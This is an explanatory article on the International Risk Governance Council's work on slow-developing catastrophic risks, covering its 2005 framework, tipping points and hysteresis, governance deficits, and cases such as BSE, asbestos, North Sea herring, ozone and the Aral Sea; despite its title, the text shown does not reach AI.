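# The International Risk Governance Council on slow-developing catastrophic risks, and how its principles fit AI

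## The Council and the ideas behind its work, 2003 to 2009

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) was a non-profit foundation in Switzerland that worked from 2003 to 2023 on risks too widely spread for any one government or firm to handle. It described itself as a science-based think tank and a neutral platform, and it focused much of its work on new technology. Its reports covered nanotechnology in food, bioenergy, pollination, carbon storage and how a failure in one utility network can bring down another. From 2011 it also studied what it called slow-developing catastrophic risks, which grow almost unseen and may end in sudden and lasting change. That work drew on the framework for governing risk it published in 2005 and on a few ideas from the study of complex systems.

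### Founding, funders and status

By the late 1990s, several crises, rapid technical change and more frequent and severe natural disasters had left many people feeling that policymakers were losing control, according to the timeline on IRGC's website. Scientists struggled to give officials the certainty they asked for. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, trace the plan for a new body to informal talks at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland, where a small group from business, government and universities agreed that somebody ought to work on how societies govern risk. They write as insiders, since Granger Morgan chaired the Council's scientific and technical committee and Marie-Valentine Florin ran its secretariat.

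The Swiss State Secretariat for Education and Research decided to establish the Council in 2003, and the Secretariat's head, Charles Kleiber, was the driving force. The State Secretariat, the Swiss development agency, the reinsurer Swiss Re, the consultancy Oliver Wyman and three electricity companies (Électricité de France, ATEL and E.ON) helped fund the Council's first nine years. The governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea also gave money or help in kind. Several of these backers had a direct stake in the risks the Council discussed, which is one reason its claim to neutrality mattered.

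The Council had no legal power. It could bring officials, scientists and companies together, commission studies and publish recommendations, which anyone was free to ignore. Switzerland suited this role because it is outside the European Union and has long hosted bodies such as the World Health Organization. The Council's neutrality also limited what it could publish officially. In 2010 it had a report ready on solar radiation management, the idea of reflecting more sunlight away from the Earth to slow warming. The Board was uncomfortable issuing an official report on such a disputed subject, so the text came out under its authors' names. The Council later did the same with a few other controversial topics.

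After almost a decade the State Secretariat reviewed what the Council had contributed and proposed that a Swiss university host it, so that research and teaching there would gain more from its work. In June 2012 the Council's secretariat moved from Geneva to the campus of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, which paid most of the costs from then on. EPFL set up an International Risk Governance Center in 2016. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2018* (2019), the Center and the foundation were independent bodies from that year and worked together under the same initials. According to EPFL, the Center ceased its activities on 31 July 2023, which ended this arrangement.

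### Why the founders spoke of "governance"

According to Morgan and colleagues, the Council's founders judged that many risks like cross-border air pollution cannot simply be "managed" or "controlled". The people who cause the pollution, the people who breathe it and the officials who could restrain it answer to different authorities, and they may not agree on how bad it is. By contrast, a factory owner can manage the risk from a dangerous machine by fitting a guard, because she knows the hazard, owns the machine and can order the change.

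The word "governance" came from political science, where it describes the many actors and processes that lead to collectively binding decisions, as van Asselt and Renn explain in *Risk governance*. They also ask whether talk of risk governance changes how people conceive of and manage risks or is merely a new fashion. The suspicion is fair, because the Council uses the term both for how people make decisions about risk and for a list of virtues those decisions should have, including transparency, accountability and fairness, and such a list commits nobody to much.

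However, IRGC (2017), a short revised introduction to the Council's framework, points to two practical differences between governance and management. Governance begins earlier, while the parties are still settling what the problem is and whose it is. It also considers what people worry about and value, alongside what experts can measure.

### The 2005 framework

Ortwin Renn, a risk researcher at the University of Stuttgart, led the team that wrote the framework, which the Council published as a white paper in 2005. The reprint (Renn 2008, in *White Paper on Risk Governance*) covers risks that begin in one country and cross into others, such as air pollution, and risks that begin in many countries at once and add up to a global effect, such as carbon dioxide emissions. IRGC defines risk by how uncertain and how severe the effects of an event or activity are for "something that humans value",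 which can include more than money and lives.

The work has four phases. In the first, pre-assessment, the parties agree on what the problem is: who has a stake in it, how far it reaches in space and time, what rules already apply, and whether there are early signs of trouble. IRGC's example is the American subprime mortgage crisis that started in 2007. IRGC argues that a pre-assessment would have framed the danger as one to the whole economy, arising from weak regulation, political pressure to widen home ownership, and financial products that few people could understand. But this argument is made in hindsight, and the example does not show that regulators following the procedure in 2005 would have defined the problem so broadly.

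The next step is appraisal, which combines risk assessment and concern assessment. Risk assessment covers the familiar technical questions of what could cause harm, who or what would be exposed to it, and how much stress they could withstand. Concern assessment systematically studies what the affected people believe, fear and hope for. IRGC considers concern assessment a key feature of the framework because perceptions shape how people behave towards a risk, whether or not those perceptions are accurate.

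In the third phase, characterisation and evaluation, the parties judge the risk. An acceptable risk needs no further reduction. A tolerable risk is worth taking for its benefits as long as somebody reduces it, and the Council puts nuclear power generation in this category. An intolerable risk is one people should avoid altogether. The fourth phase, management, covers choosing and implementing measures, then monitoring and review. The Council wanted different people to be responsible for appraisal and management, so that those who study a risk are not also defending a decision about it. It wanted both groups to share the other phases. All four phases include two-way communication and involve the people whom the risk affects.

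The North Sea herring fishery shows roughly what a full cycle looks like. Regulators ignored signs that stocks were very low, and they closed the fishery after it collapsed in 1975. It reopened in 1981 with better monitoring. When the warning signs returned in 1995, regulators involved the fishermen who would bear the short-term losses and quickly imposed quotas. By 2003 the stock had recovered without another closure. IRGC credits the mix of stock science and attention to the industry's concerns. The case predates the framework, so it is an example of the practice the Council wanted to spread but not a test of the framework.

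The third phase includes another step that the Council continued to use in its later work. Before choosing a response, the parties classify the state of their knowledge about the risk, using the framework's four labels.

A risk is simple when its cause and remedy are both clear. Car accidents are the standard example, because compulsory seat belts bring a clear benefit that few people dispute. A risk is complex when its causes are hard to trace and quantify, as with a blackout on a large electricity grid. Hospitals depend on the grid, the grid depends on fuel supplies, and a fault in one place can spread through the rest. Experts can normally work through such problems with enough research. A risk is uncertain when the data are missing or poor, for instance when somebody releases a new organism into the environment before anyone has finished studying its effects. A risk is ambiguous when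 people interpret it differently because they approach it from very different positions. The Council's example is genetically modified crops in Europe. Companies promoted the benefits and submitted evidence of safety, but much of the public distrusted that evidence. In 2015 the European Union let member states restrict or ban the cultivation of crops that its own food safety authority had approved.

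These labels describe the state of knowledge about a risk and don't measure how bad the harm would be. Most real risks fit more than one label, and the mix can change over time. The labels help match the response to the difficulty. More measurement helps with an uncertain risk but does much less for an ambiguous one, where people disagree partly over values. For ambiguous risks, the Council recommends involving a wider range of people in the decision.

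### How gradual change turns sudden

The technical part of the framework separates a hazard from the thing it may harm. Gradual dangers often don't fit this division because they build up inside the thing itself. A fish stock may shrink, or a lender may accumulate bad loans, for years with no apparent outside hazard. The Council borrowed ideas from the study of complex systems to describe such cases. It explained them most clearly in its guidelines on systemic risk, IRGC (2018), though the ideas are much older.

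A complex adaptive system is a set of many parts that respond to one another and to their surroundings, so nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole by studying each part separately. In road traffic, for example, each driver only keeps a distance from the car in front, yet a jam can form without an accident. Ecosystems and economies are also complex adaptive systems.

Feedback, an effect that acts back on its own cause, holds complex adaptive systems steady or upsets them. Negative feedback dampens a change. A thermostat switches the heating off as the room warms, which keeps the temperature near its setting. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives other customers more reason to withdraw their money. The terms do not mean good or bad, and positive feedback is usually the dangerous kind. While negative feedback prevails, a system stays within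 a regime, a stable state to which it returns after small disturbances. IRGC notes that complex adaptive systems often have more than one such state and can flip between them. A lasting move from one to another is called a regime shift, or critical transition.

The usual picture of a regime shift is a ball in a landscape with two valleys, which the Council took from Marten Scheffer's 2009 book *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society*. The ball is the present state of the system, the valleys are its two regimes, and the slopes are the negative feedback that rolls the ball back after a nudge. Past the hilltop between the valleys, the slope carries the ball into the other valley. The ball can change valleys in two ways. An outside shock may knock it over the hilltop while the landscape stays the same. Or the landscape may change gradually, as underlying conditions shift, until the ball's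 valley has flattened and the ball rolls away with hardly a push. The tipping point is the threshold past which a small further push produces the shift.

Someone who watches only the ball will see the first route coming more easily than the second, because on the second route the ball hardly moves for a long time while its valley is disappearing.

A small equation makes this exact. Let x be the position of the ball and h the slow outside condition, and let the ball move at the rate

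dx/dt = h + x − x³

When h = 0, the ball can rest at x = −1 or x = 1, and the hilltop is at x = 0. If the ball starts on the left and h rises slowly, then by h = 0.3 the left resting place has moved only to about −0.79, but the hilltop has moved to about −0.34. A push of about 0.45 is now enough to tip the ball over, compared with 1 at the start. At h ≈ 0.385 the resting place and the hilltop merge, the left valley disappears, and the ball rolls across to x ≈ 1.15.

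If h falls to 0.3 again, or even to zero, the ball stays on the right because the right-hand valley is still there. It comes back only when h falls below −0.385. This property is called hysteresis, and it means that reducing the push to the point where the old state was lost does not restore that state. This is why waiting for proof can do so much harm. A government that returns its policy to where it stood just before a collapse may find that nothing recovers. The herring fit the pattern loosely, since the first recovery followed a closure and not merely a return to somewhat lighter fishing. They do not prove it, because a depleted stock needs time to regrow in any case.

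The equation is a toy model that assumes two valleys, or stable states. Some systems have only one, and these change smoothly as conditions change and return the same way when conditions reverse. It takes evidence to tell whether a particular fishery or economy has a second stable state, and that evidence is often thin before the shift has happened.

Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt. In the picture it corresponds roughly to the distance between the ball and the hilltop, the quantity that fell from 1 to 0.45 above. The picture leaves out adaptation, but Renn includes it in *Emerging Risks*, where he describes organisations that can rebound after any shock and recover from unforeseen kinds of stress. The picture also shows that resilience can be undesirable, since a bad regime may have a deep valley too.

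The two routes can work together. IRGC describes how shrimp farmers in Southeast Asia cleared mangrove forests, and how each clearing brought in income but removed a little of the shore's natural protection against cyclones and tsunamis. When the 2004 tsunami struck, the areas without mangroves were devastated, while areas that had kept their mangroves lost less. A later cost-benefit study suggested that the loss of biodiversity had cost more than the shrimp farms had earned.

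## Why institutions miss gradual hazards: the Council's account, 2009 to 2012

Institutions act late on gradual hazards partly because a system can lose stability while its visible state hardly changes, which gives little warning to anyone watching only that state. But in many of IRGC's cases, somebody warned of the danger early and the people in charge still did little. Between 2009 and 2011 the Council published several reports on why this keeps happening.

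### The 2009 list of deficits

The longest of them is IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), which some later lists misdate to 2019. IRGC had tried out the idea in a 2008 concept note, and it published a short policy brief in 2010. While working on subjects as different as nanotechnology and electricity networks, the Council had noticed the same faults recurring, and it collected 23 of them.

A risk governance deficit is a gap or a failure in how people handle a risk. The countries around the Indian Ocean had no warning system when the tsunami struck in 2004, which was a gap, although the Pacific had had one since 1965. Britain laxly enforced its 1989 ban on certain cattle offal in human food, which was a failure.

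Ten of the deficits arise when people assess a risk. Assessors may miss warnings, lack facts, or not know how the public sees the risk. They may leave out people with a stake, misjudge what society will accept, or pass on distorted evidence. They may also misunderstand a complex system, notice too late that it has changed, trust a computer model too much or too little, or fail to imagine a surprise.

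The other thirteen arise when people manage a risk. Managers may ignore warnings, choose a poor strategy, consider too few options, or neglect who pays and who benefits. They may fail to enforce their own rules, overlook side effects, put the near future ahead of the distant one, or balance openness and secrecy badly. Organisations may lack money and skills, each hold only part of the responsibility, or mishandle a resource that many people share. Managers may also treat a hopeless conflict as negotiable, or fail to adjust when something unexpected happens.

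IRGC intended the list as a checklist that officials and companies could use to review their own procedures. Its distinction between assessing and managing risks is useful for gradual hazards, because more research can help a ministry that doesn't know about a hazard but does little for one that knows and prefers not to act.

### Warnings missed and warnings ignored

A warning system can miss a real danger (a false negative) or warn of one that does not exist (a false positive). With the same data, a more sensitive system will catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms.

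Any such system has trouble detecting gradual hazards because their early effects are small beside ordinary variation. IRGC gives the example of a new technology that raises the risk of a disease that is already common. Suppose a region normally sees 1,000 cases a year. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and statisticians commonly discount changes smaller than about twice that. If the technology adds 20 cases in its first year, 40 in its second, 60 in its third and 80 in its fourth, the increase stands out only in the fourth year, after 200 people have become ill. If the disease normally struck one person a year, doctors would notice the 20 extra cases in the first year.

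AIDS shows how far a hazard can spread unnoticed. The virus causes no obvious symptoms for years, and researchers who reviewed the medical literature estimated that some Americans carried it by the 1960s. Doctors in Los Angeles first diagnosed the disease in 1981. American doctors reported the first 100,000 cases over the next eight years and another 100,000 in about two more. In 1988, the US government began a national effort to educate the public.

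In other cases managers received a warning and did not respond. IRGC's main example is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which British cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. In 1979 a royal commission recommended minimum processing standards for the plants that made such feed, but the incoming Thatcher government withdrew the proposed rules and let the industry decide. Vets diagnosed the disease in 1986. In May 1988 a meeting at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control concluded, by analogy with related brain diseases, that it might pass to people. Two years later a domestic cat developed a very similar disease. Officials still told the public that British beef was safe. The first human case appeared in 1995, and by September 2009 the human form had killed 165 people in Britain. IRGC attributes part of the delay to an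 "unwillingness to know", since the knowledge would have hurt the beef industry.

The Council also counts over-reaction as a deficit. In the 1970s three studies linked huge doses of the sweetener saccharin to bladder cancer in rats. Canada banned it as a food additive. American regulators proposed the same, but Congress suspended the proposed ban and required a warning label instead. Later research found no consistent evidence that saccharin harms people, and the United States dropped the label in 2000.

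The list is less useful to an official who has to decide before the outcome is known. In 1988 the evidence that BSE could infect humans was an argument by analogy, and the evidence against saccharin a decade earlier came from an experiment on animals. It is hard to say that the BSE evidence was plainly stronger at the time. IRGC can classify BSE as a warning that officials ignored and saccharin as one they exaggerated because it knows how both turned out. An official who remembers saccharin has a reasonable argument for waiting.

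### Time horizons and shared responsibility

IRGC thought the tendency to neglect long-term risks in favour of daily needs was arguably the most pervasive deficit. Politicians focus on the next election and executives on their shareholders. Even charities with long-term causes may chase short-term publicity to raise money.

Asbestos is the plainest case. Britain had records of its dangers by 1898, and in 1931 it introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, medical checks and compensation. Officials enforced them only partially, out of concern for the industry's finances. Licensing and exposure limits followed in 1984 and a full ban in 1999. The cancers appear 10 to 50 years after a worker first breathes the fibres. An official who enforced the rules strictly in 1935 would have imposed costs on factories at once, but the lives saved would have shown up between 1945 and 1985. IRGC cites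 a 2002 estimate that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the next three decades.

Responsibility for a hazard can also lie with the wrong body or be split among too many. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe, so any strong measure against BSE would have hurt the farmers and slaughterhouses it was supposed to help. The Department of Health, which was responsible for public health, communicated with the ministry slowly or not at all. In 2000 the government created a separate Food Standards Agency. IRGC noted in 2009 that the new arrangement had not yet been tested.

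The Swiss-Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 shows the same weakness between countries. A power line in Switzerland failed after sagging close to a tree, which put extra load on a second line that could bear it safely for no more than 15 minutes. The Swiss operators tried to restore the first line, then telephoned the Italians to ask them to reduce their imports. The Italians could not see the state of the Swiss network, and it is unclear whether anyone told them that a line was down. The second line also failed, and more than 56 million people lost power. Although this was a fast accident rather than a gradual hazard, it shows that a shared system can fail even when two competent organisations each look after their own part.

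Commons problems are harder still, because the people involved may fully understand the danger. A commons is a resource that everyone in a community may use, such as a fishing ground or the atmosphere. Suppose ten fleets share a fishing ground, and each extra 100 tonnes a fleet lands this year reduces future catches by 300 tonnes, spread evenly over all ten. The fleet that lands them gains 100 tonnes and loses 30, so each fleet benefits from overfishing whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each gains 100 tonnes and loses 300.

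IRGC lists the usual remedies. A government can assign rights to the resource, as when it caps emissions and lets firms trade permits. It can monitor users directly, which tends to be expensive. Or the users can agree to limit their use, which works well if they can keep out free riders, who benefit without limiting their own.

### The 2010 factors behind new risks

The Council then examined how risks arise, and *The Emergence of Risks* (IRGC, 2010) describes twelve contributing factors. IRGC calls a risk "emerging" if it is new, or if it is familiar but appears in new or unfamiliar conditions.

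The Council's idea of cause in this work is worth a moment. It used what philosophers call the INUS model, in which no single factor produces the outcome alone, but certain combinations do, and several different combinations may each be enough. IRGC's schematic example has five of them, with letters standing for factors:

A × B × E, or A × B × C × D, or C × E × F × G, or C × E × H × I, or C × E × J

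Removing A here blocks only two of the five routes, while removing both C and E blocks all five, since every route needs at least one of them. So a manager who cannot trace exactly how a risk will develop may still reduce it by working on the factors that many routes share. But nobody has such a list of routes for a real economy or ecosystem, and the Council did not claim to have one.

Its twelve factors are scientific unknowns, loss of safety margins, positive feedback, differences in people's susceptibility, conflicts over interests and values, social change, technological advances, temporal complications, poor communication, unequal access to information, perverse incentives, and malicious acts. Three of them matter most for gradual hazards.

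Temporal complications arise in two ways. The harm may appear so long after its cause that people have trouble detecting it, as with asbestos. Or people may know when the harm will come, but it lies beyond the period that analysts, managers and politicians care about. One of IRGC's cases, public finance in ageing societies, is of the second kind, because a government can count its future pensioners decades ahead.

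Loss of safety margins means a system has used up its slack. According to the Council, modern systems are more connected and faster than older ones, and often under more stress, so a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. The power line that could carry its extra load for only 15 minutes is an example. Like the ball's distance to the hilltop, the margin can shrink unnoticed for years if no shock arrives. Letting it shrink usually saves money too, and spare capacity looks like waste in a quiet year. *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks*, an article on the twelve factors, places this one among the most relevant to systemic risks because it comes largely from how a system's parts depend on one another.

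Perverse incentives may encourage excessive risk-taking or discourage prevention. IRGC's example is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would appear richer in protein when buyers tested it. For gradual hazards, the discouragement of prevention matters more. In a concept note that preceded the report, IRGC had pointed out that short-term rewards may discourage people from preventing long-term risks, and that concentrated economic interests often oppose early measures. The firms that would pay for a measure know who they are and can organise against it, but the people it would save usually do not know that they are in danger.

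The Council was fairly optimistic about this factor, arguing that societies create most incentives themselves and so can correct them through regulation. That is true in principle, but the same concentrated interests will be present when the regulation is discussed.

IRGC (2011) examined obstacles inside organisations, including those that arise when the surroundings of an established technology change. The rules for such a technology seem adequate because they have worked for years, but the infrastructure ages, staff grow complacent, and managers become too confident that they could cope with the unexpected. The Council considered commercial aviation a useful example of why such risks need good management. This complacency is hard to correct with more data because it comes from success, and the recent data are all good.

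### Four reasons, and two fisheries

The lists from 2009 and 2010 together contain 35 items, with a good deal of overlap. IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) mainly sets out a seven-step procedure, but it also gives a much shorter explanation, based largely on Renn's work, of why people underestimate systemic risks.

Renn's first reason is that people intuitively expect a cause to be close to its effect in time and space, and in a complex system it may be neither. Second, everyone is responsible for a part of the system, but nobody has the legitimacy to act on the whole. Third, people learn by trial and error, which misleads them near a tipping point because results stay good until they turn disastrous. (IRGC writes that feedback "remains positive" during this time, meaning favourable results, not the self-amplifying loops of the previous section.) Fourth, each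 actor does better in the short run by free riding, leaving others to reduce the risk.

The capelin fishery in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, which IRGC had described in 2009, is a good case for testing these. Capelin are small fish that cod, seabirds and marine mammals eat. In the 1970s boats caught up to three million tons of them a year. The stock then began to decline, and in 1985 scientists recommended a complete halt to capelin fishing in 1986. The Joint Norwegian-Soviet Fisheries Commission felt unable to follow this advice for political reasons and set a quota, but the boats could not find enough fish to fill it. The fishery closed and reopened only partially in 1991. Many of the animals that fed on capelin grew poorly or died.

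Much of the cause lay where people were not looking, with the herring, another fish whose young grow up in the same sea. Herring had been scarce since the late 1960s, so scientists had rarely studied what they did there. In 1983 more Atlantic water than usual flowed in, and huge numbers of young herring and cod survived. The herring ate the young capelin, the cod ate many of the maturing ones, and fishing boats caught others. Some scientists had suggested such mechanisms before the collapse but had not established them.

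Trial and error fits this case too. For years the capelin had kept coming despite enormous catches. The stock could withstand such fishing only while there were few herring, but the experience made the catches seem sustainable in general.

Distributed responsibility fits this case less well, because one commission set the quota for the whole stock and had clear advice. It is uncertain whether free riding explains the commission's decision, because IRGC gives no detail about the "political reasons". Either country might have feared that the other would catch the fish it left, but that is a guess. The case also isn't purely gradual, since only three years passed between the inflow of 1983 and the empty nets of 1986.

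North Sea herring are a better example of slow decline. The number of adults able to breed fell quickly throughout the 1960s, and in some catches 80% of the fish were juveniles that had never spawned. Regulators had about ten years of warning before the stock collapsed in 1975, but they acted in time only when the signs returned in 1995.

IRGC gives two explanations for the difference. The industry remembered the first collapse, and it consisted of a few companies with enough capital to plan ahead. The small number of companies fits the free-riding argument. In the example of the shared fishing ground, each of ten fleets bears only 30 of the 300 tonnes it destroys. With only two fleets, each would bear 150, so taking the extra 100 would leave it worse off.

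The memory of the collapse fits Renn's argument less well. He holds that once a system has passed its tipping point, learning from the crisis is either impossible or too costly. But the herring industry did learn, and so did the managers in the Barents Sea, who now account for how many capelin the cod eat and treat an abundance of young herring as a warning. They could learn because the fish came back. Renn's claim better fits systems that do not recover, or that people have only one chance to manage.

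### Why governments acted on ozone

Despite these obstacles, governments have acted in time on at least one gradual hazard. From the 1930s manufacturers mass-produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and people believed they were harmless. In 1974 scientists found that CFCs break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United Nations Environment Programme convened negotiations in 1982. In 1985 governments signed a first convention, and scientists discovered the ozone "hole" over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in force from 1989, set a strict timetable for phasing out the gases.

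By 2005 the combined level of ozone-depleting gases had fallen 8 to 9% from its peak in the early 1990s. The decline is slow because some of the gases last for 50 to 100 years. In 2009 the IRGC cited an estimate that, around 2070, the gases could fall below the level that produces an ozone hole.

Ozone depletion had all the features that should have led to neglect. The cause was invisible and far from the effect, many industries in many countries used the chemicals, and the chemicals had worked very well for forty years. IRGC's account suggests several reasons why the problem was not neglected. Chemists worked out the mechanism without having to learn it from a disaster. The United Nations provided a forum for dealing with the whole problem. The Montreal Protocol changed countries' incentives by including trade sanctions, so a country could not simply stay outside and profit, and it set different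 terms for developing countries, which had done little to cause the damage. Manufacturers could also make money from the ban, because the replacements for CFCs were patented and worth more than the old commodity chemicals, and industry developed a substitute in three years.

The ozone case supports the view that the obstacles are real, since governments succeeded largely by removing them. The discovery of the ozone hole also helped by giving negotiators a visible sign of damage, but it cannot explain the whole effort because they had already begun work. The success looks harder to repeat with carbon dioxide, which comes from heating, transport and most of industry. No manufacturer could sell a patented replacement for all of that within three years. The Council described international cooperation on such problems as notoriously difficult.

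Ozone loss also differs in a way the Council did not discuss. On the projections it quoted, the loss reverses as the gases decline, so the atmosphere seems to have only one stable state. Governments took thirteen years after the discovery to agree on a treaty, and that delay made the recovery longer. With a hazard that has a tipping point, thirteen years might have been too long.

One success and a collection of failures cannot show how much each obstacle matters. IRGC chose examples where there was some consensus about what had gone wrong, or at least a range of opinions it could describe, and did not compare them with a sample of gradual hazards that institutions handled quietly. The Council admitted that causes are not always clear even after years of hindsight. With 23 deficits available, some of which cover both doing too little and doing too much, an analyst can find a few that fit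 almost any disaster.

### Waiting as a considered choice

IRGC's vocabulary of deficits and failures implies that whoever ignores a distant risk has made a mistake. But a government may have looked at the risk and decided that its money would do more good elsewhere. Economists compare present costs with future losses by means of a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost or benefit loses value for each year it lies ahead. A loss L that occurs in t years has, at a discount rate r, a value today of

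L / (1 + r)^t

In this example, a loss of 1,000 will occur in 40 years, and a measure costing 100 today would certainly prevent it. The next column gives the value of the same loss ten years from now, when it is 30 years away.

| Discount rate | Value of the loss 40 years ahead | Value of the loss 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 573 | 659 |
| 3% | 307 | 412 |
| 5% | 142 | 231 |
| 7% | 67 | 131 |

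The measure is worth taking today at a discount rate of 5% but not at 7%, and the break-even rate is about 5.9%. Two honest officials who agree on every fact about the hazard can therefore reach opposite decisions by using different discount rates.

The Council knew this, and its examples of clashing time horizons include the dispute over the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern's case for early and costly action depended on a very low discount rate. The economist William Nordhaus objected that such a rate favours people in the future over investments that would help the poor now, and that Stern should have used 3% or more. Stern replied that higher rates give future generations too little weight. IRGC compares Stern's 0.1% with the 2 to 7% in standard analyses. This exaggerates the gap, because 0.1% is only the part of his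 rate that discounts people's welfare simply for being in the future. Stern also assumed that later generations will be richer, so that an extra pound will matter less to them, which brings his full rate to about 1.4%. The difference is still large. At 1.4% the loss in the table is worth 573 today, nearly six times the cost of preventing it.

So delay alone doesn't prove neglect. It matters whether anyone made the comparison, and on whose behalf. On asbestos, IRGC describes officials who did weigh jobs, profits and tax revenue against health, and it calls their trade-off short-sighted in hindsight. The employers kept the profits while the workers got cancer. Even if the officials discounted the future only as most people do, that wouldn't settle whether one group may impose such a loss on another.

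Discounting can also go wrong when the hazard has a tipping point. At 7% the measure in the table fails today but passes in six years, when the loss is only 34 years away and worth just over 100. Waiting six years therefore looks sensible, but only if the measure will still cost 100 and still work by then. If the system crosses its threshold in the fifth year, the cheap measure is no longer available, and because of hysteresis, returning to the old policy may not undo the damage. The calculation is only as reliable as the official's estimate of where the threshold lies, which may be little better than a guess when the hazard has shown few symptoms.

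## Defining slow-developing catastrophic risks, 2011 to 2013

In 2011 the Council began to study gradual hazards that end in a regime shift as a separate class, which it called slow-developing catastrophic risks (SDCRs). It held a workshop on them in Venice in August 2011, published a concept note in March 2013 and held a second workshop near Zurich that June.

### From Venice to Zurich

The Venice workshop ran from 24 to 26 August. The Council organised it with the Istituto Veneto di Scienze, Lettere ed Arti, a learned society in the city, and invited a small group of scientists and policymakers. According to the Council, they discussed how to avoid the catastrophic consequences of risks that develop slowly and are often "invisible", because their main effects appear only in the long term.

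One of the guests was Len Fisher, a physicist at the University of Bristol who had just written *Crashes, Crises and Calamities*, a popular book on how scientists might detect the early signs of a collapse. IRGC later asked him to write the workshop's final report. *Global challenges* (Fisher, 2018), his personal account of these years, dates the workshop to 2012, but IRGC's own pages date it to 2011. In March 2012 IRGC presented the subject in London at Planet Under Pressure, a scientific conference on global environmental change.

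Fisher's report came out as a concept note, *Preparing for Future Catastrophes*. IRGC summarises its argument on a project web page, *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*. Fisher argued that such risks are inevitable, asked whether anyone can predict them early enough to avert them, and concluded that resilient social and economic structures are the best, and often the only, way to cope with them.

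The note was the starting point for the second workshop, held on 27 and 28 June 2013 at a Swiss Re conference centre in Rüschlikon, near Zurich. The twenty participants discussed how to improve policy on slow risks that can cause sudden regime shifts, and how scientists and policymakers could understand each other better. But IRGC's *Annual Report 2013* (2014) describes the participants as coming from academia and industry, so policymakers seem to have been largely absent.

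### The definition, part by part

*Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (Nursimulu, 2015), a review that drew on both workshops, gives the fullest definition. It defines an SDCR as a risk whose development is hardly discernible "at first or by non-experts" but which may lead to a critical transition, and so can have catastrophic consequences in deaths or economic losses.

The "or" in the first part of the definition joins two rather different situations. AIDS spread for years without anyone noticing. Scientists saw the Barents Sea capelin decline, but the commission set a quota against their advice. The definition counts both as hard to discern, so an official who learns that a risk is an SDCR still does not know whether to monitor it more or to get people to act on what experts can already see.

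The next part of the definition, the critical transition, excludes asbestos, even though IRGC had used it in 2009 as a leading example of neglect. Asbestos was a slow and hidden risk that killed a great many people, but they died one by one over decades, and no system flipped from one state to another. IRGC describes SDCRs as specific to complex systems whose feedback loops can carry them past a tipping point. Where no such point exists, a late response still prevents some of the harm, and a government can tighten its rules step by step.

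The definition uses the words "may lead" because there is often little evidence of a tipping point in advance, so a risk needs only to be possible to qualify. That is sensible for a warning, but it makes a risk very hard to rule out. Anyone who suspects that a slow trend has a hidden threshold can call it an SDCR, and decades without a collapse would not prove them wrong.

The last part of the definition requires deaths or economic losses but sets no minimum for either. It is also narrower than the Council's 2005 framework, which defined risk by effects on anything that people value. Under the later definition, the extinction of a fish species or the end of a way of life counts only to the extent that it causes deaths or economic losses.

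### Catastrophe with and without loss

In Venice, according to IRGC, "catastrophe" had a different meaning: any tipping point, critical transition, regime shift or collapse, whether the change was good or bad. Mathematicians who study abrupt changes use the word in much the same way. A murky lake that suddenly clears after years of reduced fertiliser runoff from farms has undergone a catastrophe in this sense.

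The choice of definition affects both how people should respond to catastrophes and what it means to call them inevitable. If a catastrophe is any abrupt transition, the sensible response is to understand it, and one might even want to hasten it, but if it is a great loss, the obvious response is to prevent it. Most ecologists would accept the fairly modest claim that complex systems will sometimes change abruptly. The claim that these changes will sometimes kill many people or ruin an economy is much stronger, because the damage depends partly on how well people have prepared. Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the stronger one, but a reader who meets both in the same body of work can easily confuse them.

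The neutral usage also avoids a problem with defining SDCRs by the losses they cause, as the Council did. Many transitions ruin some people and enrich others, and the word "catastrophic" obscures whose gains and losses are being counted. The Aral Sea, which IRGC lists as an example of systemic collapse, shows how much this matters.

### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, a salt lake between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was once the fourth-largest lake in the world, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish body that studies threats to humanity. Two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, feed it, and water leaves only by evaporation. From the 1960s the Soviet Union greatly expanded the irrigation of cotton and other crops along both rivers, so less and less of their water reached the lake. It has lost about 90% of its former size. The rounded figures below cover the first three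 decades.

| Year | Surface (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salt (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,000 | 1,090 | 10 |
| 1976 | 56,000 | 760 | 14 |
| 1989 | 40,000 | 360 | 30 |

Evaporation removes water and leaves the salt behind, so the lake grew saltier as it shrank. Multiplying the 10 grams of 1960 by 1,090/360 gives about 30, the figure for 1989. Around 1960 boats landed more than 40,000 tonnes of fish a year. The native freshwater species could not breed in such salty water, and the shallows where they spawned dried out. Commercial fishing had ended by the early 1980s, when the lake still held roughly half its water.

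Was this a critical transition? For the water, the answer is no. Let Q be the river water that arrives each year, A the surface of the lake, and e the depth of water that it loses each year to evaporation, less what falls as rain. The lake stops shrinking when

Q = e × A

Before 1960 the rivers brought in about 56 km³ of water a year, so net evaporation (e) was about 56/67,000 km, or 0.84 metres, a year. If irrigation leaves only 20 km³ a year, the lake settles at about 24,000 km². The lake evaporates less as it shrinks, and this negative feedback gives it only one stable size for each inflow. If the rivers returned, the lake would refill. This calculation leaves out changes in the local climate and the splitting of the lake into separate basins, which began in the late 1980s, but neither is likely to give the whole lake two stable sizes at the same inflow.

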